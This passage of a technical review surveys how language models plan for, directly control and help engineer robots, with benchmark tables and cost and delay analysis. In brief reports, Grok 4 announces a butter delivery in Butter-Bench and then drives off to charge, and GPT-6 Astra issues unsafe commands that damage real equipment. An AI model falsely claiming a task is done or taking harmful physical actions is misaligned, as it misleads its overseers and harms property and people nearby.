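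The macros helped weaker models most, because many of their programs at the basic level didn't run. A stronger language model therefore helps more when people supply less ready-made code. A company that has already written good macros for its robot may gain little from a better model on the same tasks, though macros also limit the robot to what their designers had in mind. Even S4 gives the language model a lot of help, since its "basic" functions include two vision models (SAM3 and one that points at objects) and a solver that works out joint angles. No setting tests what the language model could do without them.

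### Repeated attempts

Most models did better when they could read their program's output and try again. Adding camera images made the results worse than text feedback alone, while a separate VLM's written description of what had changed helped more than either. Fu and colleagues suspect that models rarely train on code together with pictures of a physical task. This weakness may already be out of date, because all 12 models predate GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes that model's jump in spatial reasoning.

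With such descriptions and several attempts, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic functions (M4) than using macros with one attempt (S2). Its results with basic functions could even match those with macros and several attempts (M3). Repeated attempts can therefore replace much of the human-made structure.

Fu and colleagues built these lessons into CaP-Agent0, a harness (software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act). At each turn, it collects nine candidate programs and has a model merge them into one. It also supplies nine helper functions that Gemini 3 Pro extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. However, the helper functions came from successes on those same seven tasks, and the human programs had only one attempt.

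The tests on LIBERO-PRO are more informative because they used different tasks and compared the harness with trained policies. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 succeeded 25% of the time and CaP-Agent0 20%. When they changed the instruction to name a different object, π0.5 succeeded less than 1% of the time and CaP-Agent0 16%. This fits the earlier evidence that vision-language-action models (VLAs) often ignore the instruction and act on the picture. But CaP-Agent0 still failed 84% of the time with the changed instructions, so the comparison mainly shows that the two approaches fail for different reasons.

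One more experiment isolates the language model's contribution unusually well. Fu and colleagues took Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model for writing code, and trained it by trial and error on three simulated tasks. They rewarded it when its program worked. Average success in simulation rose from 20% to 72%. They then ran its programs on a real arm, with 25 attempts at each of two tasks:

| Program writer | Lifting a cube | Stacking cubes |
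|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 24% | 12% |
| Qwen after training | 84% | 76% |
| Human | 92% | 84% |

The perception and movement functions stayed the same, so the whole improvement came from better programs. Before the training, Qwen often wrote programs that moved the gripper to the destination and opened it without first picking anything up. But Qwen improved by training on these tasks, and a model that only got better at ordinary programming might improve less.

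Programs remain weak at tasks such as pouring or inserting a peg, where the robot must continuously correct its movement while touching something. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code from images and text, calls physical grounding the central bottleneck for this approach, because code consists of discrete steps and physical movement is continuous. Fu and colleagues suggest having a language model write the plan and a VLA carry out the delicate parts.

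### Household errands without an arm

A language model's planning is hard to measure when the robot it controls also makes physical mistakes, such as dropping things. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using a small wheeled robot with no arm. Standard software handled mapping, obstacle avoidance and driving, so the language model only had to choose among simple actions, such as driving to a point on the map, taking a photo or sending a message.

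The errand was to fetch butter for someone in an office. The researchers at Andon Labs, the company that built the test, also split it into five parts. In one, the user had left the expected spot and the robot had to notice and ask where they were. Each model tried each task five times. Three people attempted the same tasks by remote control, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the building:

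| Task | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole errand | 100% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Find packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Identify butter | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice absence | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait for pick-up | 67% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
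| Plan a long route | 100% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 40% | 27% | 37% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

These are failures of planning and perception, since the robot barely had to do anything physical. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and drove to its charger six seconds later. On the long route, where the robot could travel only four metres at a time, models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the target, even when a wall was in the way. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60% on that task to luck, because its failed attempts happened to carry the robot around the corner.

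Gemini ER 1.5, a version of Gemini that Google tuned for reasoning about the physical world, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, while the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30. This is weak evidence against such tuning, because the difference is small and could be explained by model size. Google hasn't said which Gemini model it tuned, but Gemini ER 1.5's response times resemble those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The result does suggest that the tuning wasn't enough to make up for whatever else separates the two models.

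The scores are from 2025 and are probably a poor guide to current models. *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) describes a similar division of labour with GPT-6 Astra and a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Astra marks a destination on a map, a conventional planner finds a collision-free path, and a controller walks the robot along it. The robot found a bed, went on to an area with fruit and vegetables, and returned to the same bed after the researchers had switched off some of the lights. The models in Butter-Bench struggled with much simpler routes, although one successful demonstration isn't comparable with a success rate.

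### A humanoid that calls skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, applies the same idea to tasks that also need hands. Many humanoids have a language model that interprets the request, a VLA that turns it into commands, and a controller that keeps the body balanced and coordinated. To test whether the VLA is still necessary, the researchers removed it and let GPT-6 Astra call a small library of skills for walking to a place, picking up objects, putting them down, opening a drawer, and taking something out of it.

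The robot, again a Unitree G1, first explores the room while Astra chooses where to look. Astra then uses the images and laser scans to build a simulated copy of the room, which records things the robot can no longer see. During a task, Astra picks a skill and a target, gets a report of whether the skill worked, and decides what to do next.

In a kitchen new to the system, the robot gathered coffee bags on the counter and threw away spoiled cartons. In another demonstration, a user asked for some forgotten medicine, and the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer. HomeBody needed no training data from that kitchen and no new policy, but it relied on skills that people had already built. The demonstrations don't compare Astra with an older model, so they don't show how much Astra contributed to the success.

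The system is also slow. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) points out in *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* that the team greatly sped up its videos.

### Where the lower layer sets the limit

SayCan's results make it possible to separate the planner from the skills beneath it. If p is the share of instructions that the model plans correctly, and q is the share of correct plans that the robot completes, then

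success = p × q

Dividing the completion rate by the planning rate gives q. If q stays the same, it is also the success rate that the robot would reach with a perfect planner:

| Case | Planned correctly (p) | Correct plans completed (q) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN, mock kitchen | 70% | 87% | 61% |
| PaLM, mock kitchen | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| PaLM, real kitchen | 81% | 74% | 60% |
| PaLM, tasks with drawers | 100% | 33% | 33% |

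Switching from FLAN to PaLM left q almost unchanged, so nearly all of the gain in planning immediately improved the robot's performance. On the 21 drawer tasks, PaLM planned every one correctly but the robot's manipulation skills failed two-thirds of the time, so a better planner could not have helped.

Companies seem to be closer to the drawer case. Figure's Helix, for example, uses a small language model. Sharrock and colleagues take this as a sign that movement, rather than reasoning, limits current demonstrations such as unloading a dishwasher. But speed is another reason to choose a small model, as they acknowledge, so the choice doesn't prove that a larger one would be useless.

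A good language model can also raise q, so the limit isn't entirely fixed. SayCan's planner got no direct report when a skill failed, while CaP-Agent0 and HomeBody can detect a failure and try again. If a skill works a third of the time, three independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. This assumes that a failed attempt does no damage, which is reasonable if the robot misses a grasp but not if it drops a glass.

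Trying again doesn't help if the robot lacks the skill. A humanoid that can only walk, pick up, put down and open drawers can't fold a shirt, whichever language model controls it. The model would have to build the missing skill from more basic functions, as in CaP-X, or specify the movements itself.

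## General-purpose language models controlling robots directly

In direct control, a language model specifies the robot's movements itself, with no trained robot policy beneath it. Earlier models did this so badly that roboticists mostly used them as planners. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, and some later models do it well enough to beat dedicated robot policies on some tests. These models are slow, though, and often fail when the gripper has to touch something precisely.

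### One turn of the loop

Direct control is a loop in which the model receives camera images and the robot's current position, requests a movement, and then receives new images showing the result. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a typical version for two simulated arms. At every turn, the model gets one image from a head camera and one from each wrist, plus seven numbers for each arm: three for the gripper's position, three for its angle, and one for how far it is open.

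The model outputs a command that lists only the numbers that should change. If it outputs `right_z: 0.95`, the right gripper moves to a height of 95 cm and everything else stays the same. The model also writes a short note describing the scene and the reason for the movement. The cameras don't measure depth, so the model has to estimate distances from ordinary pictures.

Conventional software then checks the target, plans a path, works out the joint angles, and sends commands to the joints 25 times per second. If the arm can't reach the target, the model gets an error message and the arm stays still. After each movement, the software reports how far the gripper ended up from the target. None of this software was trained on data or recognises objects, so the language model makes every decision that depends on understanding the scene.

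Looking again after each movement lets the model correct its mistakes. In one test, Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of all the coordinates without explaining the change. On the fifth turn of one attempt, Astra noted that the wrist camera now showed the near edge of the table, concluded that it had confused forward and back, and changed direction. On turn 19, it lifted the scissors it was looking for. Astra succeeded in four of eight such attempts, all in scenes it could handle without the reversal. The command's description listed the reversed limits, which may have given Astra a hint.

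A model can also write code instead of outputting one position at a time. In a simulated piano test by the same team, Astra wrote a program that set 45 joint positions for two robot hands 20 times per second, and revised it after seeing which keys had sounded. The team scored the performances by F1, which combines the share of played notes that were correct with the share of required notes that Astra played. After 33 attempts, Astra reached 0.90 on a two-handed "Twinkle, Twinkle", about the same as a controller trained by trial and error. On an excerpt from a Chopin nocturne, it reached only 0.60 after 150 attempts.

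### Anthropic's tests of earlier models

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, published Anthropic's tests of twelve language models in July 2026, two months before Astra. The models included several generations of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their performance depended at least as much on how they were connected to the robot as on which model it was:

| Simulated robot | What the language model controls | Best result |
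|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | The motors, or a program that drives them | Never stood up from the floor |
| Four-legged | The motors | Kept its balance, but could not stand up |
| Four-legged | A program that drives the motors | Balanced for nearly two seconds |
| Four-legged | Speed and direction, with a trained walking policy beneath | 54 out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |
| Arm | The gripper's movements | 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
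| Arm | The gripper's movements, with a cursor for measuring distance | 32% of a smaller set of the tasks |
| Arm | Corrections to a trained policy | Much better than direct control, but worse than the policy alone |

The kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, came from the LIBERO benchmark. Each model made 200 attempts at direct control. Success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5%, and the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded in only 11 attempts. Partial progress improved more clearly, with Claude Opus 4.6 reaching, touching and grasping the right object much more often than Opus 4.

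The cursor is a small red X that the model can move over the image from the gripper's camera to get the name and distance of the object under it. With the cursor, Mythos Preview succeeded in 16 of 50 attempts across ten of the tasks, up from 3 of 50 without it. A depth map of the whole scene contains similar information but made little difference. This suggests that the model could often identify the object it needed but couldn't convert the object's position in the image into a distance in metres.

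Berman and colleagues also had the language models supervise MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model (VLA). MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept it, edit it or replace it. On the 40 standard tasks, every language model lowered MolmoAct's success rate. Mythos Preview lowered it more than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did because it overrode good proposals too often.

The researchers then tried three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Several newer models had some success, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Supervision can therefore help when the policy hasn't learned the task, although this test had only 36 attempts per model.

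On a real four-legged robot, most failures came from poor spatial understanding. Grok 4.1 Fast saw the target table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. No model completed a full loop of the office corridors.

### Astra on RoboDojo

*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms, divided among five abilities. Generalisation tasks change the lighting, background and objects, and scatter up to 25 distracting items on the table. Memory tasks depend on something the robot saw earlier, such as an object that a conveyor belt has since carried out of view. The other tasks test precision, long sequences and open-ended instructions.

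Zhang and colleagues gave Astra and the older GPT-5.5 50 attempts at each task, or 2,100 in total. DeepSeek-Flash made ten attempts per task. They compared the results with published scores for 40 robot policies, of which DM0.5 was the best. The figures are success rates in per cent:

| Model | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
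| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| DM0.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| π0.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| MolmoAct2 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Astra ranked first even though nobody had fine-tuned it for the benchmark. But its lead over DM0.5 depends on the choice of tasks. The average gives each of the five abilities equal weight, and without the open-ended instructions DM0.5 would lead 23.7% to 20.4%. Williams notes that Astra held first place only briefly.

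The individual tasks show how different Astra is from the robot policies:

| Task | Astra | Best robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 60% | 0.7% |
| Arranging the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solving an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Building a tower | 2% | 78.7% |
| Inserting tubes | 0% | 59.3% |
| Playing the matching tile in a game | 0% | 90% |

In the tile game, Astra could identify the correct tile but never completed the task. When building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. These are failures of execution, as were most of π0's failures in the tests by Fang and colleagues. Astra's advantage is largest on tasks that need only a simple movement once the robot has worked out what to do.

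The comparison with robot policies isn't entirely fair, because Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages and the policies did not. The benchmark also limits how far the arms can move but not how long the model can think. Neither advantage explains the gap between Astra and GPT-5.5, because both models had the same text and software. That gap, 0.9% to 22.5%, is the most important result here because it directly measures how much a robot can gain when a newer language model replaces an older one.

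### Demonstrations and practice

Demonstrations, which robot policies mainly learn from, may be of little use to Astra. On 340 matched attempts, Astra succeeded 22.9% of the time without a demonstration. Showing it one example of the same task in a different scene, with images and gripper positions, reduced success to 17.9%. Describing the example in words reduced it to 12.9%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new scene, or that an example can't help when the difficulty is in execution.

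In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled two robot arms and could look up ten demonstrations. The demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped a π0.5 policy that could also look them up. The researchers think a model like Astra might learn more from its own attempts if it finds out whether they succeeded. Berman and colleagues' results support this. On simple control problems, such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models were mostly no better than older ones on the first attempt but improved much more over later attempts.

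Astra has learned from a demonstration at least once. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon researcher recorded a person doing a new task and gave Astra the video, and Astra then did the task with a robot arm on the first try. A single published success is little evidence of how often this works.

### Real arms

Results on physical robots range from excellent to dangerous. In tests by the evaluator Robocurve, Astra succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts to put a red block in a bowl, but in only 2 of 20 attempts to fit a round puzzle piece into its slot, Huxiu reports. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be chance. A block can land anywhere in the bowl, whereas the puzzle piece has to line up with the slot and then slide in.

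In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested Astra on a two-armed robot at the data company Toloka. On a test of choosing the right object, Astra succeeded 90% of the time when it worked from camera images, compared with 30% for a classical control program. When it had to choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier test. Ready-made skills helped weaker models in the program-writing experiments, but they can evidently limit a strong model if using them prevents it from seeing the camera images.

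Zhang and colleagues had to stop their trials on real arms because Astra repeatedly issued commands for unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment. Of the 33 attempts they kept, across 12 tasks, only one fully succeeded, at stacking bowls. The sample is too selective to give a success rate, but the trials show that a model can rank first in simulation and still be unsafe when controlling a physical arm, at least without independent software to stop it.

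### Later models and a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested newer models in November on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times in different scenes, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. The ten tasks included playing a toy piano and watering plants, and unfinished attempts could receive partial credit.

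GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol with 53.7. It fully succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in all navigation attempts.

Household chores were much harder. Across 90 attempts, the models got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Dishes are thin and laundry is soft, so both are hard to hold. The piano and the abacus also require accurate movements, but their keys and beads stay in predictable places, which makes it easier to reuse code from practice.

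Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several benchmarks into an index and reports that language models now rank first and second on it. The index measures the best system by its odds of beating π0. Those odds rose more than ninefold in the three months to November 2026, to about 104 to 1, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous 12 months.

When the odds are already high, a ninefold rise in odds is only a small rise in probability. If the final figure is 104 to 1, the starting figure was at most about 11.5 to 1, so the best system's chance of beating π0 rose from about 92% to 99%. Playground's count of nearly solved tasks is easier to interpret. On five benchmarks that it has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the same three months. That is a large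 change, although Playground sells evaluations and so has a commercial interest in the results.

### Delay

Balancing a legged robot takes about 83 corrections per second, according to Berman and colleagues. Even without extended reasoning, the language models they tested could reply only 0.2 to 0.4 times per second, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model produced its answer. Their results for legged robots show what the models might do if they were much faster, rather than what they can do on a real robot.

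The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) also paused the action during each call to Astra. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes of waiting. Huxiu reports that an attempt to have Astra control a four-legged robot 50 times per second without such pauses lasted five seconds.

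An arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while the model is thinking, so delay matters less as long as nothing else moves. If an object moves at speed v and the gripper can tolerate an error of d, the delay t between the last picture and the grasp has to satisfy

t < d / v

If an object moves at 10 cm per second and the arm can miss by at most 2 cm (invented numbers), the delay between seeing the object and reaching it can be at most 0.2 seconds. After five seconds, the object would be half a metre from where the model last saw it. The model could aim ahead of the object, but it would have to predict both the object's movement and the arm's timing. With moving objects in RoboDojo, Astra scored 62 out of 100 when it had to pick the object on a conveyor that matched one it had seen earlier, but only 4 when an image specified which object to pick.

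Having the model write a program avoids much of the delay, because the program can react at the robot's own speed. In the *VICTR* pilot, Astra first wrote software that sent positions to the arms 30 times per second and stopped them when a movement was unsafe. Similarly, a trained walking policy can handle a legged robot's fast reactions, so the language model only needs to choose a direction now and then. But the robot still has to wait for the model when the program or policy doesn't already contain the right reaction, for example if a cup slips in a way that nobody anticipated.

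### Cost, contact and the harness

*GPT-6 Astra Robots* (Blanco, 2026) reports that each run in Robocurve's tests cost $0.94 with Astra and $2.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. Toropov puts the cost of one attempt with Toloka's two-armed robot at about $5. Failed attempts add to the cost of a success. If attempts are independent, and each costs c and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost per success is c / p. For Astra, that is about $0.99 for Robocurve's block and $9.40 for the puzzle piece, assuming that attempts at both tasks cost the same.

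Much of the token use comes from repeatedly sending images and history to the model. In the Galbot Team's tests on RoboDojo, direct control used 1.132 billion tokens for 50 attempts, or almost 23 million per attempt. Letting π0.5 carry out part of the work reduced this to about 12 million per attempt.

Controlling contact is a more basic problem. Inserting a tube requires pushing with the right force and yielding when the tube catches on the rim. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Astra could only specify positions and received no force readings, so even a model that understood insertion perfectly would have had trouble. Its 4% success on precision tasks therefore reflects limits of both the model and the interface. A better interface may not be enough, though, because the Galbot Team found that Astra also had difficulty coordinating the fingers of a robot hand when it controlled them directly.

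Precision appears to be improving. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks from August 2025 to August 2026, but the leading system's odds on them rose 21-fold in the following three months. That increase doesn't show how many of these tasks the system can complete.

All these scores are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the harness. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) lists five technical reports in which Astra is connected to robots in different ways. In some, Astra commands the arm directly, while in others it is paired with a VLA, can remember earlier attempts, or is restricted to a fixed set of movements. The cursor alone made Mythos Preview five times as successful. An engineer could therefore mistake a better harness for a better model. A fair comparison has to keep the harness fixed, as Zhang and colleagues did for Astra and GPT-5.5,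 but even then the harness may suit one model better.

### Why Astra improved so much

OpenAI hasn't explained where Astra's skill with robots came from. The main candidates are practice with computers and 3D models, better reasoning, greater scale, and robot data that OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

Learning to use a computer could plausibly help a model control a robot arm, because the two tasks have the same structure, except that the arm also moves in depth. To operate a computer, a model looks at a screenshot, chooses a position to click, and looks at the result. Building objects in 3D software could teach the model about depth and rotation. Williams reports that OpenAI's launch videos included 3D models of a house and a car transmission, and that this jump in spatial reasoning prompted people to try Astra on robots. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better at computer use, scoring 72.6%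 on the OSWorld 2.0 test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Berman and colleagues' results fit this explanation too. Their cursor experiment showed that locating objects in space was a major obstacle for earlier models. When they replaced the camera images with written descriptions, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, so the newer models were getting more spatial information from the images. But none of this shows that computer use caused the improvement, because better vision from some other source would produce the same results.

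A gain of seven points on a computer test could be consistent with a 25-fold increase on RoboDojo, because a moderate improvement can have a large effect on a task with many steps. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability s, the whole task succeeds with probability sⁿ. For ten steps, raising s from 62% to 86% would raise success from about 0.8% to 22%, which is close to the difference between GPT-5.5 and Astra on RoboDojo.

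This can't be the full explanation, because RoboDojo also awards partial credit on many tasks, and GPT-5.5 still scored only 1.1 out of 100, compared with 29.0 for Astra. If GPT-5.5 had usually failed late in a task, its score should have been much higher, so it apparently failed at the early steps too.

Better reasoning could help a model work out how an unfamiliar robot behaves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra working out the rules of abstract games. It wrote the rules as a compact logical model, and on 96% of the levels it needed fewer actions than the median human tester. Astra's recovery from reversed coordinates looks similar. But Berman and colleagues found that giving earlier models more time to reason usually made little difference on robot tasks, and sometimes made things worse. Better reasoning also doesn't easily explain why Astra was so much better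 than the robot policies at pushing a T-shaped block, a task that seems to depend more on judging positions.

Scale is the hardest explanation to assess. Larger backbones helped robot policies in the ScaleVLA experiments when demonstrations were scarce. But Astra differs from GPT-5.5 in training and presumably also in size, and none of these evaluations changed size alone. Scale could also be why Astra got better at spatial tasks or reasoning, in which case it wouldn't be a separate explanation.

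Finally, OpenAI may have trained Astra on robot data. It has a reason to, because it is working on robots again. Huxiu reports that the company plans to build a humanoid, years after closing an earlier robotics team because robot data was too expensive. An OpenAI robotics employee also made the best-known Astra demonstration, in which a cheap arm painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Zhang and colleagues say they can't rule out that Astra's training data included material related to RoboDojo, a benchmark that appeared in July 2026, two months before Astra.

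All of this evidence is circumstantial. Training on demonstrations would probably help most with grasping and contact, where Astra is weakest, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Claude Fable 5.2 came second on the humanoid tasks, which also suggests that the cause isn't unique to OpenAI, although Anthropic could have used robot data as well.

Improved spatial skill is the best-supported explanation for the jump, though the other explanations could also be true. Settling the question would require training one version of Astra without computer use or 3D work and another without any robot data, which only OpenAI could do. The answer matters for forecasts because, if Astra was trained on undisclosed robot data, the jump would be an example of robot data improving robot control.

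### Will general models replace robot policies?

In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that language models could soon use robots as they already use calculators and web browsers. The model would run in a data centre and control any robot whose sensors and motors are accessible over the internet. A robot would need a software update but no new hardware, and no one would have to train a policy for its particular body. Isola accepts that robots controlled this way still perform far worse than ones with dedicated controllers. His main claim is that this approach could quickly make many existing machines intelligent, even if none of them outperforms the best specialised robot.

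Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model might handle both the reasoning and the movements well, which would leave little need for a separate policy.

Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, disagrees. He told Williams that Astra is too slow and reacts too poorly to sudden changes to take over robotics. It is also too large to run on a robot, so the robot would probably need a smaller model on board for when it goes offline. *VICTR* similarly concludes from a pilot that Astra is a capable planner but that specialised policies are still better at physical execution.

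These positions differ mainly on whether the delay will last. Berman and colleagues expect language models to become faster, and a speed-up of a few hundred times would remove much of Shen's objection. Greater speed wouldn't help a robot that has lost its connection. It also wouldn't fix poor physical contact, unless the model fails because it has too few chances to correct itself.

A robot could instead use both kinds of model. The Galbot Team had Astra choose or correct the target and bring the gripper into a good starting position, after which π0.5 took over. The pair succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, so the result isn't comparable with either model's score on the full benchmark. It does contrast with Anthropic's finding that language models made a VLA worse on familiar tasks. Berman and colleagues' language models could interfere with every movement, but one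 that hands over control before contact leaves the VLA to handle the object, which it does best. A newer language model could improve such a robot's choice of target and approach, but the VLA would still limit what happens once the gripper touches the object.

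## Language models as robotics engineers

A language model can also improve a robot without helping to control it. Much of the work in a robotics project is ordinary engineering, such as writing training code, building simulations, labelling data, connecting hardware and debugging. Language models can now do some of this work. The model finishes before the robot moves, so its slow replies don't delay the robot, and the resulting policy can be small enough to run on the robot itself.

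### Writing reward functions

Robots can learn by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, instead of from demonstrations. A policy tries movements in a simulator. A piece of code called the reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring movements more likely. If the function rewards only a finished task, the policy has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by chance. Engineers therefore add partial credit, for example for moving a finger closer to an object, but a policy can learn to collect it without ever finishing the task. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error.

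Ma and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their system, Eureka, works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy in simulation with each candidate that runs.
3. It scores each policy with a separate measure of success, which people have supplied.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its score, and the value of each part of the reward at several points during training.
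5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised candidates, and the cycle repeats.

One search lasts five rounds, so it can take 80 training runs. In a published example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target angle. The first version was

reward = exp(−20d) + x

where d measures how far the object is from the target angle and x is the distance from the nearest fingertip to the object. The second term is a mistake, because it rewards the hand for keeping its fingers away. The revised version was

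reward = 0.5 × exp(−30d) + 0.3 × exp(−10x) − 0.2 × p

where p is a penalty that applies when the object spins too fast. If x is in metres, moving a fingertip from 10 cm away to 1 cm away now raises the middle term from 0.11 to 0.27.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since in their breakdown Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. The experts were the researchers who had designed the tasks, and the training settings suited their rewards, which made those rewards harder to beat. But Eureka relied on people for the simulator and the measure of success.

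When GPT-4's feedback included only the final scores and not the separate parts of the reward, performance fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks where the researchers tested this. The older GPT-3.5 wrote worse rewards than GPT-4 but still matched or beat the experts on most of those tasks.

Eureka's most striking result was a simulated five-fingered hand that spun a pen continuously. The policy controlling the hand was first trained to turn the pen to random angles, and without that stage it couldn't complete a single spin.

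### From simulated rewards to real robots

A policy that works in simulation often fails on a real robot because the simulator gets properties such as friction and mass slightly wrong. A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies these properties during training so that the policy learns to work across a range of values. Someone has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, they may not include the real values, and if they are too wide, the policy may learn nothing.

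In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write the reward and also choose the ranges for friction, mass and other properties of the simulation. They told it to include safety terms in the reward, because a simulated robot can get a high score by straining its motors in ways that a real one can't. Their system then tested the resulting policy at different values of these properties to find where it still worked, and the language model picked ranges within those limits. On real terrain, a four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster and 20% farther than one trained with a human-designed set-up. Another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes.

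Later researchers have tried to make the loop more efficient or give the model better feedback. *Eureka* trains a new policy for every candidate, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that other researchers criticise this as inefficient. The method in *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids policy training by having the model rewrite the robot's control program after each attempt, but its best performance is lower on tasks that benefit from extensive training. In *RDA* (2026), a model looks at how the robot moved as well as the reward statistics.

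Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *HARBOR*, automated most of the simulated part of the process. Their agents install the simulator, build the task, write the reward and tune the training, and an automatic check has to pass before each stage ends. The researchers compared HARBOR with Eureka using the same Claude Opus model and the same time limit. They also tried HARBOR's policies on real robots, with ten attempts per task:

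| Task | Eureka, simulated | HARBOR, simulated | HARBOR, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0% | 88.5% | 50% |
| Putting an object in a drawer | 0% | 93.9% | 60% |
| Lifting a box with two arms | 99.7% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasping with a robot hand | 93.5% | 96.7% | 90% |

Part of HARBOR's advantage came from rules of thumb that Li and colleagues had given it, such as rewarding each stage of a long task only after the previous one is complete. HARBOR used that rule to stack the cubes.

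The automatic checks and stored advice also saved money. On a simpler task, an ordinary coding agent took 186 minutes, cost $182 and completed 29 of 50 stages across ten runs. HARBOR took 44 minutes, cost $71 and completed 48. When HARBOR redesigned its cube-stacking reward using notes from earlier work, the time fell from four hours to 30 minutes. But it had already solved that task, so the eightfold speed-up may not apply to new tasks.

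### Building simulations and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning also needs a simulator that resembles the place where the robot will work. *WorldMirror* (2026) describes a coding agent that turns a robot's videos and recorded movements into a simulated copy of the scene. The agent calls specialised reconstruction programs, compares the result with the recording, and corrects the positions of the objects, cameras and robot.

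In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 build 25 simulations of physical work, including welding, pouring wine and folding laundry. The model wrote new code for physics that existing simulators lacked. For instance, the simulated wine bottle glugs as air enters it and empties at the rate other researchers had measured for a real bottle.

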